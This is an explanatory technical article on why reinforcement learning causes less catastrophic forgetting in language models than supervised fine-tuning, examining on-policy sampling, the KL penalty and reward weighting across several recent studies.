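# Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning: on-policy sampling, the KL penalty or the reward

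## Which ingredients distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to teach the model a task or behavior, such as following instructions, solving arithmetic puzzles or refusing dangerous requests. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the developer supplies answers written by people or another model, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In RL, the model generates its own answers, a reward marks each one as good or bad, and training makes the good ones more likely. Both methods change the parameters that all the model's other abilities depend on, so learning the new task can make the model worse at old ones. Neural network researchers have called this catastrophic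 forgetting since the late 1980s.

Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to cause much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SFT raised the MMLU score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered the average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and the average on other tasks by 0.2 points. It remains unclear which part of RL is responsible, because RL differs from SFT in several ways at once.

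That result comes from experiments in which Chen and colleagues trained each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B) on one target task at a time. The tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about format and wording (13,000 training examples and 1,972 for evaluation); MMLU (12,000 and 2,042); and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a total (10,000 and 1,000). To measure forgetting, they tested each model on the two target tasks it had not trained on, on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, and on two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, generated the SFT answers, and only correct ones went into the training set. Training made two passes over the data.

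For the two larger models the results, in percentage points, were:

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
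| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO forgets less than SFT in every row, but the IFEval result is weaker evidence than the Countdown results. On IFEval, SFT also gained about seven points more than GRPO, which may explain some of its larger drop. A larger gain does not explain SFT's larger drops on Countdown.

"Gain" and "drop" have exact definitions here. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model, $\pi_\theta$ for the model with trained parameters $\theta$, and $A(\pi, T)$ for the share of task $T$ that model $\pi$ gets right. The target gain is

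$$\Delta_g = A(\pi_\theta, T) - A(\pi_0, T)$$

and the prior-task drop, over $M$ other tasks $T'_1, \dots, T'_M$, is

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[A(\pi_0, T'_j) - A(\pi_\theta, T'_j)\right].$$

A negative drop is an improvement. The drop is an average over five different tasks, so stable scores on most of them can mask a collapse on one. It also counts an answer in the wrong format as forgetting, even if the model can still produce the right answer. This may explain some of the SFT losses. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat scored by win rate against GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, and stood at 42.0% after RL on the same task. A fall to exactly zero looks more like the model answering every prompt in the style of its Countdown training than losing each skill separately, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

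### The two objectives

SFT minimises this loss for each prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta; x) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ runs over possible answers, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$ (RL researchers call this distribution the policy), and $\pi^*$ is the distribution that the supplied answers come from. In practice, training averages $\log(1/\pi_\theta)$ over the answers in the dataset instead of summing over all possible answers. This logarithm is near zero when the model gives the supplied answer a high probability and large when it gives it a low one, so the loss pushes hardest to raise the probability of text the model would rarely have written.

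RL maximises a reward, usually with a charge for moving away from the starting model:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and its subscript carries most of the difference from SFT: the answers come from $\pi_\theta$, the model in its current state. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The last term is the KL penalty, with coefficient $\beta$ (beta), which they set to 0.05. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

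$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result.

### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

An RL algorithm has to turn this objective into parameter updates from a limited number of samples. REINFORCE, the oldest of the three in use here, samples an answer, finds the direction in parameter space that would make that answer likelier, and multiplies it by the reward:

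$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers contribute nothing to the REINFORCE update and every correct answer counts the same. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) observe in *RL's Razor* that this amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with fresh sampling at each step. The name REINFORCE can refer to slightly different methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents it with a baseline subtracted from the reward, whereas the forgetting experiments use no baseline.

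The advantage is the reward minus a baseline. Lambert explains that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. The baseline does change the update for a single answer, because a wrong answer now gets a negative weight, which lowers its probability.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reduces the sampling needed by taking several gradient steps on each batch of samples. This goes wrong if the model moves far from the version that produced the samples. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once an update has moved the ratio past the edge of the band in the direction the advantage favours, the model has no incentive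 to move it further. PPO also trains a separate network to estimate the baseline.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and does without the extra network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two answers in a group of five are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Chen and colleagues used groups of five and updated the model immediately after sampling, so clipping had no effect in their runs.

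### Sampling, penalty and weighting

Chen and colleagues list three distinctions between SFT and RL as GRPO implements it: the source of the training text, the KL penalty, and the weight on each sample. *DeepSeekMath* offers a convenient way to see all of them in one expression. Every method in this family updates the model by an average of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{source}}\left[\,c\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

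and the methods differ only in the source and in the coefficient $c$. (The full version works token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word.) For SFT the source is a fixed dataset and $c = 1$. For GRPO with one update per batch, the source is the current model and

$$c = A_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right).$$

The second part of $c$ comes from the KL penalty. If training has made a token more likely than it was under the starting model, the ratio is below 1 and the term lowers the token's probability. The term also raises the probability of tokens that training has made less likely. If beta is 0, the term is zero and $c$ is just the advantage.

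Seven methods recur in the experiments on forgetting, and they combine the ingredients like this:

| Method | On-policy samples? | KL penalty? | Reward or advantage weighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No; another model or a person wrote them | No | No; every answer counts equally |
| Self-SFT | Only at the first step; sampled once from the starting model | No | Only as a filter that keeps correct answers |
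| Iterative-SFT | Approximately; sampled again at each epoch | No | Only as a filter that keeps correct answers |
| REINFORCE, 0/1 rewards | Yes, at every step | No | Yes, but equivalent to the same filter |
| GRPO, beta above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes; wrong answers get negative weight |
| GRPO, beta 0 | Yes | No | Yes; wrong answers get negative weight |
| On-policy distillation | Yes | No | No reward; a teacher's token probabilities instead |

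Self-SFT, Iterative-SFT and 0/1 REINFORCE all train on the model's own correct answers with equal weight, and differ mainly in how stale those answers are. Comparing them can therefore show how fresh the data must be, and evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that sampling once is not enough. Comparing the two GRPO rows isolates the effect of the KL penalty. Comparing 0/1 REINFORCE with penalty-free GRPO isolates the combined effect of GRPO's treatment of wrong answers and its rescaling by the standard deviation.

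The reward column does not separate the two methods cleanly. Chen and colleagues filtered their SFT data with the same reward function they used for RL, so their SFT models also benefited from a correctness check, but those models received no signal from wrong answers.

On-policy distillation keeps the on-policy sampling but replaces the reward. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher, typically a stronger model, grades it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess teacher grading each of a novice's own moves, and ordinary distillation to the novice watching a grandmaster. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the teacher's log-probability for each token as a dense reward. SFT and distillation give a signal at every token, while GRPO with a correctness check gives one number for a whole answer. The three-way list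 of sampling, KL penalty and reward leaves out this difference in density. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) include density and the optimisation procedure among the things that change when a study swaps SFT for RL.

### Three things called "KL"

Much confusion in this literature comes from one abbreviation doing three jobs.

The KL penalty is a term in the training objective that a developer can switch off by setting its coefficient to zero. It penalises distance from a reference model, which is not always the starting model. One variant of PPO that Schulman and colleagues tested penalises the distance between successive versions of the model. This limits how far the model moves in each update, but over many updates it can still drift arbitrarily far from where it started. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative form of GRPO that resets the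 reference to the current model at each round, which allows similar drift. Only a penalty that keeps the starting model as its reference directly penalises the total distance from that model.

KL drift is the divergence between the starting model and the trained model, and anyone with both models can compute it, whether or not training included a KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert shows a GRPO run with no penalty (beta set to 0) in which the logged KL climbs and then fluctuates while the reward rises.

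The penalty and the usual drift measure also take the divergence in opposite orders. The penalty is $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0]$, an average over the trained model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, report drift as $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, an average over the starting model's answers. Suppose the starting model splits evenly between two phrasings and the trained model uses the first 99% of the time. The penalty is then 0.64 and the drift measure is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). As the second phrasing disappears, the drift measure grows without limit, while the penalty never passes 0.69. The penalty can therefore stay small even when a model abandons an old way of answering, a change one might expect to count as forgetting.

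The direction of an objective is the most abstract of the three uses. Up to a constant, the SFT loss equals $\mathrm{KL}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, which averages over the target's samples and goes by the name of forward KL. The RL objective, with its penalty on, equals (up to a constant and a factor of $-\beta$) the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*_{\text{RL}}]$, where

$$\pi^*_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

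With beta at 0.05 and a reward of 1, the exponential is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Taken at face value, the formula implies that the ideal RL model is the starting model with its wrong answers almost eliminated and its correct ones in their original proportions. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the SFT target is instead the correct answers of a 70-billion-parameter model. SFT and RL therefore have different targets, even though they are commonly described as two directions of the same divergence, and this difference alone could produce different amounts of forgetting.

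Two further cautions apply. Lambert notes that the equivalence between RL and reverse KL holds only with the penalty included, so it does not strictly cover GRPO with beta at 0. And direction need not go together with the source of samples. In distillation the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} D\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\;\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\right)\right]$$

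where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $y_{<n}$ is the answer up to token $n$, $\rho$ is whichever model writes the text, and $D$ is a KL divergence in either order. Setting $\rho$ to the student makes training on-policy. Piskorz and colleagues compute $D$ over the whole vocabulary at each position, which lets them pair either writer with either direction. SFT and RL do not offer that freedom.

### What an ablation has to hold fixed

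An ablation removes or swaps one ingredient to test whether forgetting changes. It is informative only if everything else stays the same, but four things in particular tend to change as well.

Prompts are easy to rule out as a difference between the methods, because Shenfeld and colleagues gave SFT and RL the same prompts for each task.

Target gain is harder to control for. A model that learns nothing from training usually doesn't forget anything either, so a drop in its other abilities is hard to interpret without knowing how much it gained on the target task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings, kept those within two accuracy points of the best available trade-off, and compared the resulting curves at equal new-task performance. Chen and colleagues mostly report one run per method, so readers have to weigh each method's gain against its drop themselves,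 as with IFEval above.

Changing the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, can change how much a model forgets even when the training method stays the same. Piskorz and colleagues find that it matters more than who writes the text. Chen and colleagues list a single rate for each model size (0.0001 for the two small models, 0.000005 for the two larger ones). The same rate may not suit both methods equally well, though sharing one is a sensible default.

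Two methods trained for two epochs can still receive different numbers of updates. Self-SFT in these experiments keeps every correct answer out of five per prompt, so one pass over its data can include several times as many examples as there are prompts. Piskorz and colleagues instead fix 150 optimisation steps for every run and repeat each configuration with three random seeds.

No study can hold all four fixed at once. If two methods learn at different speeds, equal learning rates and equal numbers of updates will give unequal gains, so equalising the gains means letting one of the others differ. An experimenter can at best vary the settings widely enough to show that the answer does not depend on them.

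Even a nominally simple swap can change more than it seems to. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO beat a method that trains only on the current model's correct answers, and credits the finer weighting of samples. But the GRPO runs also took their rewards from a learned model, where the simpler method used a plain correctness rule. (The comparison concerned accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, and forgetting did not come into it.)

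Removing an ingredient can show whether it is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO without its KL penalty still forgets little in most of their settings, so the penalty is not necessary for the protection in those settings. It could still be sufficient, because adding a penalty to SFT might be enough to protect a model. Testing that requires starting from SFT and adding one ingredient. Iterative-SFT does this by adding fresher samples to SFT, without the penalty or the negative weights.

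Removing one ingredient at a time can also mislead when the ingredients are redundant. Suppose on-policy sampling and the KL penalty are each enough to keep a model close to its starting point. Removing either one would then change little or nothing, because the other would still keep the model close. Someone who ran both ablations would wrongly conclude that neither ingredient matters, unless they also tried removing both together.

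## Does the protection survive when the KL penalty is removed?

The KL penalty is the natural first explanation, since it discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, and a model that hasn't changed can't have forgotten anything. Developers originally added it to RL to stabilise training and make it harder for the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues note that practitioners then noticed it also reduced forgetting, and they credit the observation to Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that led to ChatGPT.

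InstructGPT's results are not strong evidence that the KL penalty prevents forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 with SFT and then with PPO, using a learned model of human preferences as the reward. The PPO objective included a KL penalty, but the models still got worse at several public benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Researchers call such losses an "alignment tax". Raising the KL coefficient lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on those two tests. Mixing updates on the original pretraining text into PPO, at a suitable ratio, reversed the losses on both tests and lowered the reward only slightly.

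The ablations below use GRPO with rewards that a program can check. They don't show whether the penalty matters more when the reward comes from a model whose errors the policy can exploit, as it did for InstructGPT.

### Switching the penalty off

Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with beta at 0.05 and again at 0, on all their models and target tasks. Gains on the target task and drops on prior tasks were similar with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. They conclude that the penalty does not explain why RL forgets so little. That seems right for most of their settings, but IFEval was also the task on which GRPO with the penalty forgot most in both Llama models (1.6 points for the 1B model and 3.4 for the 8B, against 0.3 or less on the other two tasks). So the penalty may have made a difference in just the runs where RL had some forgetting to prevent, though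 two models on one task are too few to establish this.

Shenfeld and colleagues left the KL penalty out of all their GRPO runs. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, on picking up a can. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common-sense reasoning, truthfulness and programming. With GRPO, scores on these benchmarks stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose, whereas with SFT they fell. The results show that RL can keep most of its advantage over SFT without a penalty, but not what a penalty would have added, since no GRPO run used one.

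Training on many tasks in a row is a harder test, because small losses can accumulate. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven visual question-answering datasets in sequence. After the last one, the SFT model averaged 54.0% across all seven, and its scores had fallen by an average of 10.4 points from their best. GRPO with the KL penalty (beta = 0.01) averaged 60.0%, with a fall of 2.3 points, and GRPO without the penalty averaged 59.5%. On ScienceQA, the first dataset, both GRPO models finished at 93.0% and the SFT model at 76.1%.

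The half-point difference makes the penalty-free model look somewhat better than it was. Its training became unstable on the last three datasets, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times from the previous dataset's checkpoint before it converged, so the 59.5% reflects only the successful attempts. They take the instability as a sign that the penalty mainly helps optimisation and does little directly against forgetting. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since a model can also lose old abilities when training collapses.

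Lai and colleagues also tested the final models on three general benchmarks, which tell a less tidy story. MMMU has college-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. Each model answered once with written-out reasoning and once directly. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark and answer style | Starting model | SFT | GRPO, beta 0.01 | GRPO, beta 0 |
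|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 39.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

Without the penalty, GRPO still scores far higher than SFT on MMMU and MMLU-Pro. But on POPE with reasoning it falls 12.4 points below the starting model and 7.2 below SFT, while the penalised model improves. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the unpenalised model hallucinates notably when it reasons before answering. When it answers POPE directly, it scores higher than both the starting model and the penalised one, so it can probably still see what is in a picture. The problem seems to be in its written reasoning, which these runs rewarded only for format. A penalty on every token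 would restrain that text even where its content does not affect the reward.

### Sequences of unfamiliar tasks

The seven datasets that Lai and colleagues used came out two to seven years before the model they trained. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the model's pretraining data may have included similar material, which would make the skills easier to retain. They built a benchmark called MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning) from five datasets released between May and October 2025. The tasks involve medical images, shortest paths through a map, geometry, jigsaw-like visual puzzles and financial charts. They looked for tasks where the starting model scored poorly and gave the correct answers a low probability.

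They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on the five tasks in sequence. Their standard GRPO had no KL penalty, but they also trained the two smaller models with a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.04. The table gives the average accuracy across tasks, measured right after training on each task and again at the end of the sequence, and the difference between the two averages.

| Model and method | Right after training (%) | At the end (%) | Loss (points) |
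|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SFT | 57.53 | 35.33 | 22.20 |
| 2B, GRPO, beta 0 | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| 2B, GRPO, beta 0.04 | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
| 4B, SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| 4B, GRPO, beta 0 | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 4B, GRPO, beta 0.04 | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| 8B, SFT | 62.59 | 42.59 | 20.00 |
| 8B, GRPO, beta 0 | 66.06 | 56.56 | 9.50 |

Without the KL penalty, GRPO still loses only about half as much as SFT at every model size. But a loss of ten points is much larger than the near-zero drops that Chen and colleagues found after training on a single task. General abilities also declined, with the 4B model's average across eleven outside benchmarks falling from 59.5% to 53.1% after penalty-free GRPO and to 44.9% after SFT.

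Luo and colleagues say that the KL penalty makes the model learn less without reducing forgetting, but their figures seem to support this only for the 2B model. With the penalty, the loss shrinks from 11.6 points to 6.5 in the 2B model and from 10.9 to 6.5 in the 4B model. The 2B model also learned seven points less, so it had less to lose, and it finished two points lower than without the penalty. The 4B model gave up less than a point of learning and finished 3.7 points higher, so the penalty does appear to have protected it.

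However, that 3.7-point gain comes almost entirely from one task. On the map task, the 4B model finished at 32.7% with the penalty and 15.3% without it, while the 2B model finished at 4.4% with it and 17.1% without. Excluding the map task, the penalty changes the final average by less than a point at either size. The task gives no credit unless every step of the route is correct, so small changes in the model can change its scores a lot. Luo and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, and I would not conclude much in either direction from a single task on which the two model sizes gave opposite results.

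In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the spread of their results over three random orderings of the material. They split the 200 image categories of the ImageNet-R dataset into ten tasks of 20 categories and trained Qwen2-VL-2B on each task in turn, with five labelled images per category. They did something similar for object detection on the COCO dataset, with five tasks and a 7B model. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best score to its final score.

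GRPO forgot 22.9 points (±4.4) on ImageNet-R without the KL penalty and 20.0 (±4.9) with it. On COCO, it forgot 8.2 points without the penalty and 6.7 with it. Lou and colleagues ran the same ablation on RaPO, their variant of GRPO, where the penalty reduced forgetting from 6.1 to 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and from 2.7 to 1.4 on COCO. Forgetting was lower with the penalty in all four comparisons, but none of the differences is clearly larger than the noise. Lou and colleagues call the effect modest, and it is small compared with the gap between GRPO and SFT, which forgot 39.8 points on ImageNet-R.

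### Which behaviour the penalty constrains

The penalty may do so little partly because GRPO computes it only on prompts from the training task. During training on Countdown, every prompt is a Countdown puzzle, and the penalty compares how the current model and the reference model answer those puzzles. If an update also changes how the model responds to a dangerous request, the penalty does not directly penalize that change, because no such request appears in the training batch. The penalty can still help indirectly, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer, but how much it helps depends on how similar the old and new tasks are.

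Luo and colleagues make this precise by deriving a limit on how much an old task can suffer. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the model after learning the old task and $\pi$ the model after further training. Let $\eta$ be a model's average reward on the old task, $B$ the range of that reward, and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. Then

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

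where $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token, $\mathrm{KL}[\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi]$, on old-task prompts that $\tilde\pi$ has answered.

The proof starts with a single prompt, where the average rewards of two models can differ by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between their answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the KL divergence. The limit still holds after averaging over prompts because the square root is concave. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, or $H$ times their mean.

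For a task scored from 0 to 1, with answers of 1,000 tokens and a per-token divergence of 0.00001, the limit is $\sqrt{500 \times 0.00001}$, or about 0.07, so accuracy on the old task can change by at most about seven percentage points. At a per-token divergence of 0.002 the limit reaches 1, the largest change possible on this scale, so it no longer constrains accuracy. For long answers the guarantee therefore covers only very small changes in behaviour. A model can change far more than this and forget nothing, for instance by rephrasing answers that remain correct.

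The bound is more useful for identifying what to control. The GRPO penalty averages over new-task prompts and the current model's answers, while $\bar D$ averages over old-task prompts and the old model's answers, so a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless find that drift on the new task predicts forgetting well, but this does not show that penalising the drift helps. The distinction also fits the InstructGPT result, because pretraining updates act directly on old text and a larger KL coefficient does not.

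A second reason is that the penalty is small unless the model moves much further than it needs to. Suppose the starting model solves a puzzle 10% of the time. The nearest model that always solves it is the starting model with the wrong answers removed, and its KL divergence from the start is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3. With beta at 0.05, the penalty is 0.12 and the reward gain is 0.9, so the penalty barely discourages the model from learning the task. A divergence of 23 would bring a penalty of 1.15, more than the entire reward. If training on the model's own samples already keeps it from moving that far, the penalty prevents very little.

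Luo and colleagues tried to constrain old-task behaviour without keeping any old data. Near the old parameters, the old-task divergence is approximately a quadratic function of how far each parameter has moved, weighted by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to that parameter. Estimating the Fisher information would require old-task text, so they instead use how far each parameter moved while the model learned the old task, assuming that training moves sensitive parameters more. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), penalises further movement in the parameters that moved most (the top 2.5% in the two larger models, 10% in the smallest).

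Adding CPO to GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, hardly changed the 4B model's average right after training on each task (69.7% against 70.1%), but it raised the average at the end of training from 55.9% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final average of 56.2%, so the choice of parameters matters. The 8B model gained about as much as the 4B. The 2B model benefited much less, with forgetting falling only from 14.8 points to 11.5.

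This is good evidence that a constraint aimed at old behaviour can prevent forgetting without hindering learning, but weaker evidence for the theory behind CPO. The derivation leads to a quadratic penalty, but penalising the squared movement of the selected parameters gave a final average of only 57.4%. Nearly all of the benefit depended on penalising the absolute movement instead, which keeps most of the protected parameters almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues chose that form because distance travelled gives only a rough ranking of the parameters, and they argue that a squared penalty allows many small changes that add up.

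### Stronger penalties and other forms

The ablations with a stated coefficient compare zero with 0.01, 0.04 or 0.05. They show that RL can do without a penalty of that strength on new-task prompts, but none of them tries a range of larger values. Under the idealised RL objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A model that starts at 10% accuracy could therefore still reach about 94% with a beta of 0.2, 45% with 0.5, but only 23% with 1. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would shift these figures, but a penalty several times stronger than the ones tested need not prevent the model from learning the task. Whether it would reduce forgetting is an open question, and the InstructGPT experience with PPO suggests it might not.

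Lou and colleagues found that a different kind of drift penalty works much better, even on new-task prompts. Among answers to the same prompt that all earn full reward, some drift much further than others from what the previous task's model would have written. Plain GRPO treats those answers as equally good. In a first experiment, they took groups where every answer was correct and gave no reward to answers with above-average drift, which reduced forgetting. When they withheld the reward from the low-drift answers instead, forgetting got worse. This intervention changes which correct answers the model learns from, so it is more convincing evidence than a correlation between drift and forgetting would be.

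RaPO turns the idea into a bonus added to each answer's reward. For an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, with $\pi_t$ the current model and $\pi_{t-1}$ the model from the end of the previous task, the drift is

$$\bar D(y) = \max\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_t(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{t-1}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})},\;0\right)$$

and the bonus is $0.5\,e^{-20\bar D(y)}$. An answer with no drift earns the full 0.5. If the current model finds each token about 5% likelier than the previous model did, the bonus drops to 0.18.

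Adding only this bonus to GRPO reduced forgetting from 20.0 points to 8.4 on ImageNet-R and from 6.7 to 2.6 on COCO. RaPO's second component replaces each group's standard deviation with a running average so that the size of updates doesn't jump between tasks. With both components, forgetting fell to 4.7 on ImageNet-R and 1.4 on COCO. The running average alone reduced forgetting on ImageNet-R to 13.2, a larger improvement than the ordinary KL penalty's, even though the running average doesn't measure distance from any earlier model.

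So the choice of prompts cannot fully explain why the ordinary penalty is weak. Lou and colleagues emphasise that the bonus is added before GRPO compares the answers in a group, so it can change their ranking. GRPO's normalisation probably adds to the effect. In a group of correct answers, the task reward cancels out and only differences in the bonus remain. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales those differences up to the usual size of an advantage, however small they were. On prompts the model has already mastered, where the task reward alone would provide no learning signal, the bonus therefore produces a full-sized update that favours staying close to the earlier model.

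The choice of reference model matters as well. When Lou and colleagues measured drift from the original pretrained model instead of the previous task's model, RaPO's forgetting on ImageNet-R doubled from 4.7 points to 9.4. This makes sense in a long sequence of tasks, because the original model never learned the earlier ones and staying close to it does nothing to preserve them.

Their baselines also help with a question that ablating GRPO cannot answer, which is whether a penalty would protect a model trained with SFT. One baseline is Learning without Forgetting (LwF), an older method that adds a second objective to SFT: on the new task's data, the model must also match the output probabilities of the previous task's model. That makes it a close cousin of the KL penalty. Putting it beside the GRPO ablation gives forgetting, in points, with and without a penalty for both training methods:

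| Setting | SFT | SFT with LwF | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 39.8 | 26.8 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| COCO, 5 tasks | 13.4 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 |

On ImageNet-R, the penalty helps SFT by 13 points and GRPO by about 3. On COCO, it helps them by 6 and 1.5 points. This is what we would expect if RL and the penalty are partly redundant. However, LwF and the GRPO penalty are not identical, and LwF is far less dependable than RL. When Lou and colleagues split ImageNet-R into 20 tasks, LwF reduced SFT's forgetting only from 41.9 points to 40.4. On ten tasks from ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult images, forgetting rose slightly with LwF, from 66.9 points to 68.5. GRPO forgot 17.4 and 28.9 points in those two settings.

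## Does it matter who wrote the training samples?

GRPO without a KL penalty still differs from SFT in two ways. It trains on answers sampled from the current model, and it gives wrong answers a negative weight. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the same chemistry questions with four objectives, one for each combination.

| Objective | Author of the answers | Learns from wrong answers? |
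|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes |
| REINFORCE, 0/1 rewards | The current model | No |
| SFT | GPT-4o | No |
| SimPO | GPT-4o for correct answers, an outside model for wrong ones | Yes |

For SFT they sampled up to 16 answers per question from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and kept one that was correct. SimPO uses the same correct answers but pairs each with a wrong one. Its loss for a correct answer $y_w$ and a wrong answer $y_l$ is

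$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one, and the push fades once the correct answer is several times likelier. Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO because directly lowering the probability of wrong answers made training unstable.

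REINFORCE gave much the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO gave much the same trade-off as SFT. Negative examples therefore made little difference to the trade-off, whoever wrote the answers, but changing who wrote them made a large difference. At equal accuracy, models trained with the two on-policy methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, had also drifted less from the starting model.

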